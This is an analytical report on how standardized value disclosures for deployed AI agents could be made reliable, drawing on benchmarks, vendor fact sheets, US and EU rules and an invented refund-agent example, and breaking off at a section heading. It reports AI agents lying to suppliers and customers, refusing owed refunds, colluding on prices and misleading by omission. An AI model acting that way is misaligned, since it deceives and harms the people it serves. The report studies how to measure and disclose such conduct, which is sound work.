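# Standardized value disclosures for deployed AI agents: what would make them reliable

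## What a value disclosure is and who would use it

A value disclosure is a published statement, in a standard form, of how an AI agent tends to act when its goals conflict. Its readers are the organisations that buy agents and the regulators that supervise them. In *AI Risk Profiles*, Sherman and Eisenberg (2023) proposed a common format for describing an AI system's risks before anyone uses it. A value disclosure is narrower and covers situations where an agent cannot do everything people want from it.

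*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A hypothetical example is a refund agent that handles 50,000 requests a month for an online retailer. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, issues or refuses the refund, and writes the reply. A software vendor built and runs the agent, and the retailer is the buyer.

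An honest answer sometimes costs the retailer money. For example, a customer whose kettle failed after the 30-day return window may ask whether it is too late for a refund. It is not, because the warranty still covers the kettle. An agent that replies only that the return window has closed saves the retailer the refund but misleads the customer. The buyer wants to know how often the agent does this.

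### What the disclosure describes

The *model* inside the refund agent is the trained AI system that a developer supplies. The vendor adds a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer writes. Developers also write system prompts for their own products. The vendor also gives the model tools and permissions, such as access to the order database and authority to issue refunds of up to $200. The *deployment* is the agent in use, including its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and setting.

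Two deployments of one model can behave differently, so a disclosure has to name the deployment it covers. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks could document their agents. They point out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. Their record of a deployment also includes the person or unit accountable for it and when the configuration was in force. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) take a similar view in *The importance of AI character*. They define an agent's character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions, and they count the system prompt and any output filters as part of the system that has that character.

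A *value* is anything an agent gives weight to when it must choose, such as honesty or the retailer's profit. A list of values predicts little about what the agent will do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", since honesty can conflict with other aims, such as warmth, and someone must decide whether a white lie is acceptable. A useful disclosure therefore reports *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under stated conditions, expressed as frequencies. For example, it would say that the agent "misleads the customer in 1 of 100 conversations in which the truth would cost the retailer money" rather than that it "values honesty". A *value profile* is a set of scores, one for each value or disposition measured.

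### Intended, measured and guaranteed behaviour

A disclosure can state what the developer intends, what tests measured, or what the deployer guarantees. Readers can easily take one for another.

A *model spec* is a document in which a developer publishes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI says its spec is partly a target and "not a claim" that its models already behave this way perfectly; the company usually writes it for a point up to three months ahead. It gives four reasons why models depart from the spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, may accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and can never cover every situation that arises in use. A model may also have produced the right answers in training for unintended reasons, which then lead it to depart from the spec in new situations.

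The retailer also has to account for the vendor's instructions. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override, from defaults, which they can. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can change. If the vendor's system prompt tells the refund agent never to bring up the warranty, the retailer can no longer rely on the developer's published intention to know what customers will hear.

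Measurements come from tests, and developers publish many of their results in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that comes out at release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities and safeguards as well as honesty and safety in agentic work. Outsiders also run tests. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses, gives each model $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Models behave differently in this same job. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused customer refunds, Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, and GPT-6 Astra, which was tested earlier, never lied.

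TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs of the competitive version, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The article cautions that a simulation does not prove how a model would act in a live business. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A looser definition would give a higher count of lies from the same conversations.

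A guarantee is a promise about one deployment, and somebody is answerable for keeping it. Hsu and colleagues propose a form in which the deploying institution claims that its agent functions reliably and specifies the level of autonomy, domain, kinds of action and controls the claim covers. The institution also states how long the claim holds and which changes void it. Hsu and colleagues' draft concerns agents staying within bounds and leaves fairness and other matters to other documents, but the form would suit a promise about honesty equally well. Such a promise need not depend on the model behaving well. For example, the vendor could send every refusal to a human clerk before the customer sees it.

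Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 4,000 of the refund agent's 50,000 monthly requests set the truth against the retailer's money.

- The developer's spec tells the model not to mislead users, so the intended number of misled customers is zero.
- In the vendor's tests the agent misled 1 customer in 100, which would come to 40 a month.
- The vendor wants a margin, so it guarantees no more than 3 in 100, or 120 a month, and offers compensation above that.

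All of these statements can be made in good faith, and the true figure may still be different, perhaps 4 in 100, or 160 customers a month.

### What buyers and regulators need

The retailer is choosing between agents for one job, so it needs the same frequency for each candidate, measured in conversations that resemble its own. An average for honesty across medical, legal and political questions would help it very little. Few buyers currently ask for any such measurement. *What Kind of Person Is Your AI?*, advice to companies from the law firm Baker Botts, notes that employers check references for people in positions of trust, while most ask only whether an agent works. The firm advises companies to treat developers' published specifications and outside evaluations as part of checking a vendor.

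Vendors who can fill in a disclosure form as they like tend to write about whether their product works. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) is an interview study of the fact sheets that vendors complete for public agencies. It describes one vendor that, when asked for performance evaluations, reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Agency staff stressed that they needed concrete technical and governance information, such as where the data came from, although one public-sector participant preferred to leave out the technical workings.

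A regulator has to compare many firms, find the ones that stand out and, where necessary, act against them. Hsu and colleagues write that financial regulators lack even a shared vocabulary for this, and that they and everyone else who relies on an agent depend on the deploying institution's description of itself. To act, a regulator also needs a claim specific enough that a firm could be shown to have broken it, and a record of who tested the claim, when, and on which version of the agent.

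These needs conflict. The retailer learns most from testing the agent with its own return policy and kinds of customer, but those details make the result hard to compare with another firm's. Hsu and colleagues address this by separating the profile an institution validates in its own environment from a benchmarked profile produced under reference conditions that are the same for all. Confidentiality is another obstacle. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the government on telecommunications and information policy, makes the content and form of a disclosure depend on its audience and allows that some disclosures might be confidential. A regulator investigating the refund agent may want transcripts of the failures that include customers' details, which no vendor could publish. A short public statement backed by a confidential file might meet both needs, but a single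 document probably would not.

### When a disclosure is reliable

A measurement can be consistent and still be wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high, a person who weighs 70 kilos will see 73 every time, and anyone who relied on that reading to meet a weight limit would get the wrong answer. The scale still has excellent *repeatability*, which for a test of an agent means that the result stays the same when the wording, the test items or the grader change.

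The buyer of an agent also wants *predictive validity*, the degree to which a test score forecasts behaviour in actual use. In the invented case, the refund agent misled 1 customer in 100 in tests and 4 in 100 in use. The vendor could repeat the test all year, get 1 in 100 every time, and still underestimate the number of misled customers by 120 a month. Repeatability is therefore not enough, but it is necessary, because a single reading from a scale that jumped between 66 and 74 kilos could not forecast much.

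If every refund agent on the market misled customers three percentage points more often in use than in tests, a regulator could still use the test results to rank the firms, and could correct the figures once someone had measured the gap. But the gap may differ between agents. One agent may behave in use just as it did in tests while a competitor misleads customers far more often than its tests showed, and even the ranking could then be wrong.

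A disclosure also has to be current. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent's risks shift when its model changes, when it gains tools or credentials, and when its surroundings change, sometimes without anyone at the institution making a decision. Conduct can change a good deal between versions from a single developer. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games in Andon Labs' simulation. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The retailer may therefore learn very little about this month's model from a figure for last month's.

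A reliable disclosure therefore meets three conditions:

1. It is repeatable.
2. It predicts behaviour in use.
3. It still describes the agent now running.

### The case for disclosure, and a basic doubt

A buyer cannot see an agent's dispositions before purchase. A demonstration shows whether the refund agent can find an order and write a polite reply, but a tendency that appears once in a hundred difficult conversations will probably not show up in an afternoon's trial. Public documents do not supply this information either. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for published information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. The Index leaves out specialised products such as a refund agent, and by design it covers what developers publish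 about the agent, not the underlying model, so some of these agents may run on models with long system cards. But nearly all 30 rest on three families of models, so a buyer comparing two of them may well be comparing deployments of closely related models, and published information is thinnest about the deployments themselves.

People also let agents act without reviewing each step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. The wider figures across Anthropic's customers' agents are more reassuring, since 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

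Those averages don't describe the refund agent well. It ends every case by emailing the customer, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action. If clerks spent one minute checking each of its 50,000 monthly replies, the work would take 833 hours a month, or about five full-time jobs. A retailer that won't pay for this checking has to rely on the agent's dispositions.

MacAskill and Davidson extend the argument beyond single purchases. They expect AI systems to advise leaders, draft laws and run organisations, often where instructions are absent or contradictory, and they expect small effects to add up over hundreds of millions of conversations. In one of their scenarios, an agent that manages logistics for a multinational notices that a customer's orders of DNA samples and laboratory equipment look like preparations for a bioweapon. The agent alerts the authorities if its developer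 trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if it was trained only to do its job. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the choice between these characters matters a great deal, without insisting that the ethical one is always better than the obedient one. In another scenario, which depends on disclosure, a country that lags six months behind its rival in AI does not panic, because both sides' systems run under a jointly negotiated and verified constitution and each side knows what the other's AI will refuse to do.

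The main objection, which MacAskill and Davidson raise themselves, is that competition and human instructions will leave developers little room to shape an AI's character. Customers may push all developers towards the same compliant and perhaps flattering assistant, and users who dislike a model's ethical limits can rewrite the system prompt or train the model further. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the range. They reply that companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and that markets exert almost no pressure on conduct in rare events such as a constitutional crisis, so better conduct there puts a developer at little competitive disadvantage. They also argue that early products will shape what the public expects of AI. Since governments will eventually make demands about AI character, MacAskill and Davidson think it wiser to settle some of these in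 advance.

Their case rests on imagined situations and doesn't measure how large the effect is. The vending-machine results offer some support for the narrow point about competition. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model Andon Labs compared, averaging $15,515, and did not lie. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned 93% as much for about an eighth of the running cost. A buyer who saw only earnings and fees would probably choose Sol and never learn that it lied, which is a fair argument for listing conduct alongside price.

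A model may not have stable values to disclose. MacAskill and Davidson include stability in their definition of character, but a particular model may not meet that definition. The refund agent might be candid with polite customers and evasive with angry ones, or change its answer when the same complaint is reworded. The figure of 1 in 100 would then depend as much on the mix of messages in the test as on the agent. A disclosure does not require the agent to have a character in the human sense, since the retailer only needs a frequency that holds across the messages its own customers send. But if small changes in wording shift that frequency too, a single published number will mislead the retailer, however carefully the vendor measured it.

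## Existing labels, fact sheets and disclosure rules for AI

Universities, consumer groups and governments have begun to give buyers standard information about AI systems, drawn partly from independent tests and partly from the companies that sell the systems. Most of it describes a model or product in general, so buyers learn little from it about an agent that runs on a vendor's own instructions and permissions.

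### Labels from outside testers

The closest thing to a public value profile is MIT's *AI Nutrition Label*, a short summary of how a model treats the people who talk to it. The label is part of ImpactBench, a set of tests that the MIT Media Lab and partners in California launched in October 2026. Its content comes from these tests, not from developers. A simulated user talks with the model, and an automated judge marks the conversation against criteria drawn from outside experts and existing benchmarks. Researchers then review samples of the judge's marks.

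*Reading the Label on AI* (2026), from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, describes a first round of testing that covered ten models, 809 measures of behaviour and 48,540 conversations. The simulated users push back and escalate to test whether good behaviour lasts. One model that was supposed to help a stressed student began by asking for the student's own ideas but handed over a finished essay a few turns later, which a test with a single question would have missed.

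Together, the ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 69% of the tests for them but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53%. Their scores differed by up to about 16 points on the benefits and almost 39 points on avoiding harm, so a buyer who compared only their helpfulness would miss the larger difference. Averages can also mislead. The models were slightly more careful overall with simulated teenagers than with adults, but on one measure of emotional dependence they were 20 percentage points less likely to avoid harmful cues, such as promising always to be there, when talking to teenagers.

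MIT warns that the scores are "not a prediction for every person or conversation", and the small number of tests is one reason to take this seriously. If the team spread its conversations evenly, each model had six per measure. That is enough to find frequent misbehavior, but a model that misbehaves in 1 conversation in 100 would have a 94% chance of behaving well in all six. The tests would probably find no problem with the invented refund agent, which misled 1 customer in 100 in its vendor's tests.

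The label also describes models, and a vendor's system prompt could change the result. It features ten behaviours, including creativity, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but none involves a conflict between a customer's interests and those of the company that runs the agent. However, ImpactBench publishes the transcript of every conversation, so a sceptical buyer can read the evidence for a grade.

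*A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, from the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, suggests a "Loyal Agent" trustmark that would address conflicts of interest in agents that shop or handle money for consumers. The idea came out of a workshop with the GliaNet Alliance, which runs a pledge for companies willing to act as their users' fiduciaries. The mark does not exist yet, and Consumer Reports was still asking whether anyone would want it.

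The participants disagreed about what loyalty means. Some thought an agent should do no harm, while others wanted it to actively advance the consumer's interests. An agent that buys a sound kettle at a fair price but ignores a better offer elsewhere might meet the first standard and fail the second. The participants also disagreed about whether the mark should have three levels or be pass or fail. They had not settled who would certify agents, though the candidates included Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association and a movement modelled on B Corp, which certifies companies for their social and environmental conduct. Until someone settles these questions, nobody can test an agent's behaviour against the mark.

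### What vendors write about themselves

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, relies on vendors to describe their own products in an AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. Vendors must complete one to join the coalition, which keeps the results in a searchable public registry. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, and leave each government to judge the accuracy and quality of the answers.

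For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the firm TechBetter collected 39 completed sheets. Two of the researchers scored every sheet from 1 to 3 on four subjects, using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

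Vendors described the purpose of their products most fully, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score for it. Twenty-two sheets earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten sheets named the type of data but rarely the people or places it came from. On governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

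Performance is the subject closest to a value disclosure, but more than half the sheets contained no performance results (the count is 21 in one part of the study and 22 in another). Eighteen of these sheets mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor had used a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not have compared two products on the same questions. A figure like 90% would not help the retailer much either, since the remaining 10% could be harmless slips or misleading refusals.

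The registry encouraged marketing because any potential customer can search it. Vendors treated a sheet as a first introduction to their product, and one spoke of wanting to "maximize the eyeballs". They wrote that their systems would "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless, and patient support". The open-ended questions let vendors choose what to discuss, and few discussed tests that might expose a weakness.

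Many vendors were also reluctant to disclose their prompts and methods, which they regarded as their competitive edge. They assumed that anything they told a government would become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach their competitors. Others did not know the answers because they had built their products on another company's model and could not see its training data.

Both obstacles would matter less for disclosing an agent's dispositions. A vendor can publish how often its agent misleads customers without publishing the system prompt, and it can measure that rate without knowing what data the model was trained on. But it would still have little reason to publish an unflattering rate if its competitors didn't publish theirs.

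The researchers nonetheless argue that the sheets are worth keeping because they can start a dialogue. Even a vague answer gives an agency something to ask about. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. An official recalled a vendor that answered openly, if imperfectly, because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not suspect a trap. A vendor said that in its experience those who share more with state and local governments get better opportunities.

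The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the omissions. It comes from interviews with people involved with the FactSheet. The researchers, who worked in partnership with the coalition's leadership, did not compare purchases made with and without one. The argument is plausible for a city that can keep questioning a vendor until it gets an answer, but weaker for a small retailer with no bargaining power or a regulator with hundreds of firms to compare. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the sheets alone, and suggest that governments add independent audits, trial runs and their own tests.

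### What governments require

A government can demand more of AI developers than a voluntary form does, because it can refuse to buy their products. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) instructed US federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for large language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

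Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, such as a system card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A vendor could meet most of this list with documents that its model's developer has already written. An agency that wants more can use a second, optional list, which is closer to a value disclosure. It includes the results and methods of the vendor's tests for political bias, and scores for honesty or accuracy on both straightforward and ambiguous questions. It also covers system prompts and, where the vendor did not develop the model, any prompts, filters or further training that the vendor added, so the agency could learn about the product it is buying.

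The vendor supplies all this information, and the agency decides whether it is enough. Vought sets no passing score and does not require an outside tester. But he tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

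Compliance with the principles would be hard to measure. Neutrality depends partly on the developer's intent, which can't be established by counting biased answers. Truthfulness is easier to observe, but the memo leaves open whether a true but misleading answer, such as the refund agent's reply about the return window, breaks the rule.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to disclose how they intend their models to behave. Under Measure 7.1 of its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models tell the EU's AI Office which principles a model should follow and how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions. They also provide the model's system prompt and list the topics on which it should refuse to help. A buyer would want to know how the model should rank honesty against profit, but the ranking, like a model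 spec, records only what the developer intends.

The US government is withdrawing a disclosure rule for predictive tools in hospital record software, such as sepsis alerts. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified software have had to show users 31 facts about each tool, according to the blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The facts include who paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, how well it performs and how its makers tested it. In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes both this duty and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that federal certification audits will no longer examine how developers watch for a decline in a tool's accuracy.

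The old duties remain in force until December 28, 2026, the rule's effective date according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC's original proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria, by the law firm Reed Smith's count. The final rule removes only 14, but it still drops the requirement to disclose facts about predictive tools.

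In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, ONC presents the cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also held that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters said the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee such tools. If they are right, the number of clinicians who open a label at the bedside is a poor measure of its usefulness. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but each will have to do so separately.

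The same essay describes evidence from actual use in a government programme. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians reversed more than half of the decisions in which the AI had withheld approval. Some of these reversals may not reflect errors, since a cautious system might pass doubtful cases to a human by design. Even so, a hospital would learn more from these figures than from a vendor's account of how it had validated the tool. The public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

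Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, and it was before the Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it. The bill would require providers of agents that consumers appoint to act for them on large online platforms to avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow the user's instructions and keep auditable records in real time. No contract could waive these duties. The bill could cover a customer's own agent that asks a retailer for a refund, but not the retailer's refund agent, because that agent does not act for the customer.

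Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which Sen. Mark Warner's office released a few weeks before the bill, would allow the FTC to let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. This seems to mean that an agent could operate for up to six months with only its provider vouching for it.

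According to Davis Wright Tremaine, certification would also give the provider a presumption of compliance, which the FTC would have to rebut. The scheme's value would then depend on whether certifiers test how agents behave or only read what providers submit. The required records could help auditors check behavior by letting them count how often an agent had acted against its user.

### Two proposals for a disclosure law

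In *AI Transparency*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Congress should require the largest AI developers to disclose the values they build into their models. Each developer would publish a specification listing its training objectives, intended values, behavioural targets and known limitations. Developers would also publish test results, including how well their models meet those specifications, and report serious incidents. The institute does not want the government to choose the values. It expects customers to switch away from models whose aims they dislike, and courts to compare a company's safeguards with those its competitors have disclosed.

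One of the institute's examples is an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages only after a whistleblower leaked the document and journalists asked about them. The episode shows that exposure can change a written policy, but it is weaker evidence that compulsory publication would change how models behave, since a company that expects to publish its rules may write them more vaguely. The institute complains that even developers that publish such documents leave out the detail needed to check a model's behaviour against them.

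The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, wants a much shorter disclosure. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, argues on its behalf that long disclosures give users little and fall hardest on startups, which lack the legal teams of large companies. His fact sheet would have six items:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
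- links to the terms of service
- scores on well-established benchmarks

Developers of base models, the general models that other companies build on, would have to publish the sheet whatever their size, but a startup that adapts someone else's base model would be exempt. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in this exemption, but Perault gives a sound practical reason for it. A company cannot vouch for how someone else trained a model, as several FactSheet vendors also found.

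Perault's other argument is constitutional. US courts generally let the government compel commercial disclosures only if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation policies, because the law made them express a view. The same court also struck down a requirement that companies assess the risks their products pose to children. Perault expects courts to reject compulsory statements about an AI model's possible bias or future risks for the same reasons.

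This objection is stronger against the institute's specification than against a measured disposition. A developer that must explain which values it intends and how it handles contested political topics may well have to express a view, whereas "The agent misled 10 of 1,000 simulated customers in this test" is a statement of fact about a test. A court might not accept this distinction, because people could still dispute what counts as misleading and a company could call the testing too burdensome.

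Neither proposal would cover the vendor of the refund agent, because it is not one of the largest developers and did not train the base model. Yet the vendor writes the system prompt, which may tell the agent to keep quiet about the warranty. Perault would allow lawmakers to ask such companies for facts they know, such as benchmark results for their own models. Under that standard, lawmakers could perhaps ask the vendor how often the refund agent misleads customers, because the vendor can test this itself.

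## Stating a claim that behaviour can prove wrong

A vendor that has to disclose how its refund agent treats customers could publish "honesty: 8 out of 10". Nothing the agent did afterwards could prove this wrong, because nobody has said how an agent that scores 8 would behave. The vendor could stand by the score whether the agent misled 40 customers the next month or 400.

### What a single score hides

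Honesty scores often come from tests that mix several situations. One such test, MASK, measures what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a MASK score of around 45% for the model CWM and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. On this test, gpt-oss-120b was clearly more honest, but a retailer couldn't use its score to predict how many customers an agent built on it would mislead.

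MASK has more than 1,500 examples, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts into six kinds of pressure. Five kinds push or ask the model to deny a well-known fact, repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a false draft or write disinformation. Only the sixth closely resembles the refund agent's position, in which the system prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. If all six kinds counted equally, a model that was honest in 95% of the tests of the first five and 5% of the tests of the sixth would average 80%, but it would deceive almost everyone in the situation that matters to the retailer.

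Pooled scores can also exaggerate an improvement. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it wrote raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known and privately supplied facts and smaller for statistics, so the pooled figure would lead a buyer who needed honest statistics to expect too much.

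Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticise such summary scores for depending on the test's mix of situations. They also show why the stakes matter, using the example of an agent that prefers red to blue but must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Similarly, a refund agent with a mild tendency to protect the retailer's money might be truthful when the warranty plainly applies and evasive when the terms are vague.

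### From a score to a testable claim

A better claim first specifies the situation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, a test of 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including retail refunds. Before each conversation with a simulated customer, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to check that it knew what the company owed the customer. In one version, they instructed the model to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. In another, their instructions privately pressured it to avoid paying but never told it to lie.

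The 16 models with published figures made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations without the incentive, and in 0 to 54% with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate in both conditions, so an honesty rate for that model could be wrong by about 50 percentage points if it left out the incentive.

The claim must also define the act it counts. KnownLieBench counts a lie only if an AI judge can quote a false statement by the agent. The refund agent's reply about the kettle would probably not count, because it truthfully says that the return window has closed and leaves out the warranty. The definition can change the measured rate considerably. Across the 15 models whose transcripts the researchers kept, the lie rate under pressure fell from 21.9% to 14.7% when they counted only lies in conversations where the agent never mentioned what the customer was due. The retailer cares about customers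 who leave with a false belief, so its definition should include omissions.

A frequency needs a denominator. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of each day's views that went to content that broke a given policy, so a post that breaks the policy counts once for each view. For the refund agent, the matching unit is the customer's request. A rate of 20 in 50,000 requests is 0.04%, but telling the truth could cost the retailer money in only 4,000 of those requests, and among them the rate is 0.5%. The vendor should publish both figures, because a retailer that sells less reliable kettles will have more such requests.

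### The margin of error

Small tests give unsteady results. When KnownLieBench ran three models again, the lie rate under pressure for a given model and field changed by an average of 9 points. Each rate was based on only eight cases.

A result of zero also needs a margin. GPT-5.5 told no lies under pressure in 192 conversations. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection match a description, explains that finding no cases in a sample only sets an upper limit on the rate. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", puts that limit at 3 divided by the number of cases, with 95% confidence. For 192 conversations the limit is about 1.6%, so the model could still mislead up to 62 customers a month among the retailer's 4,000 difficult requests. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because the 192 conversations repeat 64 cases with more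 and less trusting customers.

The rule of three also depends on the grader catching failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check failed none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed all of them. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, so a larger sample would still have shown no failures.

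With rare events, false alarms are the greater danger. Dobi and colleagues give the relation as:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here r is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. If f and the true violation rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are harmless. Misleading replies at a rate of 20 in 50,000 are rarer still. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 1,000 would add 50 false alarms a month to the 20 real cases. People therefore need to check the flagged replies before counting them, and read some unflagged ones to find out what the grader misses.

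### The Agent Reliability Profile

The claim still has to fix the conditions under which it holds. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work at MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, designed the Agent Reliability Profile for this purpose. It describes a deployment because a vendor's documents can establish what a product is able to do, but the buyer's configuration determines what the running agent can reach. They define its scope along four axes:

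- **Autonomy tier.** The tiers run from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without anyone's approval at the time and software blocks whatever lies outside its limits. The invented refund agent would be T4.
- **Operational domain.** This covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance, such as handling complaints and sorting fraud alerts.
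- **Permitted and prohibited actions.** The draft has twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard the action is to undo. They start with reading a file and go on to moving money and creating further agents.
- **Controls.** The draft names 55, including approval steps, spending caps, logs and ways to reverse a change.

In the draft, the scope of a deployment D is S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C), where T is the tier, O the domain, A+ and A− the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls. Each part can turn out to be false. The domain claim is false if the agent carries on after a request has taken it outside its domain, and the controls claim is false if a documented control is missing from the running system. A bank may claim that its staff approve every important action, which would make the agent T2. If the approval log shows that they click "yes" by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless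 of its settings.

MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026) argues for scoped claims of this kind rather than a single claim that a system is "safe". The response is a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

The Profile also contains *floors*, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. One of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples is an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime and drafts an account of each case. Its floors forbid trying to contact a customer or inventing a fact in a draft. If the agent invented a fact in one of 1,000 drafts, it would fail even if the other 99.9% were accurate.

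A floor suits acts that the buyer can't tolerate even once in testing. The refund agent could have one against inventing a policy, which was the most common kind of deception in five of KnownLieBench's eight fields. If the agent invented no policies in 3,000 test conversations, then by the rule of three it probably does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but this would not prove that it never does.

The Profile covers whether an agent stays within its bounds, not what its values are. The refund agent could mislead every customer who has a valid warranty and still stay within its scope, because it is allowed to read the orders and send the emails. The ban on invented facts comes closest to a rule about honesty, but the kettle reply contains no invented fact. To turn the Profile into a value disclosure, the vendor would have to state the conflict between the customer's interest and the retailer's,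 define the act, and report how often the agent commits it. The Profile's existing parts would still be useful, because they identify which agent the frequency applies to.

### Describing the model or the deployment

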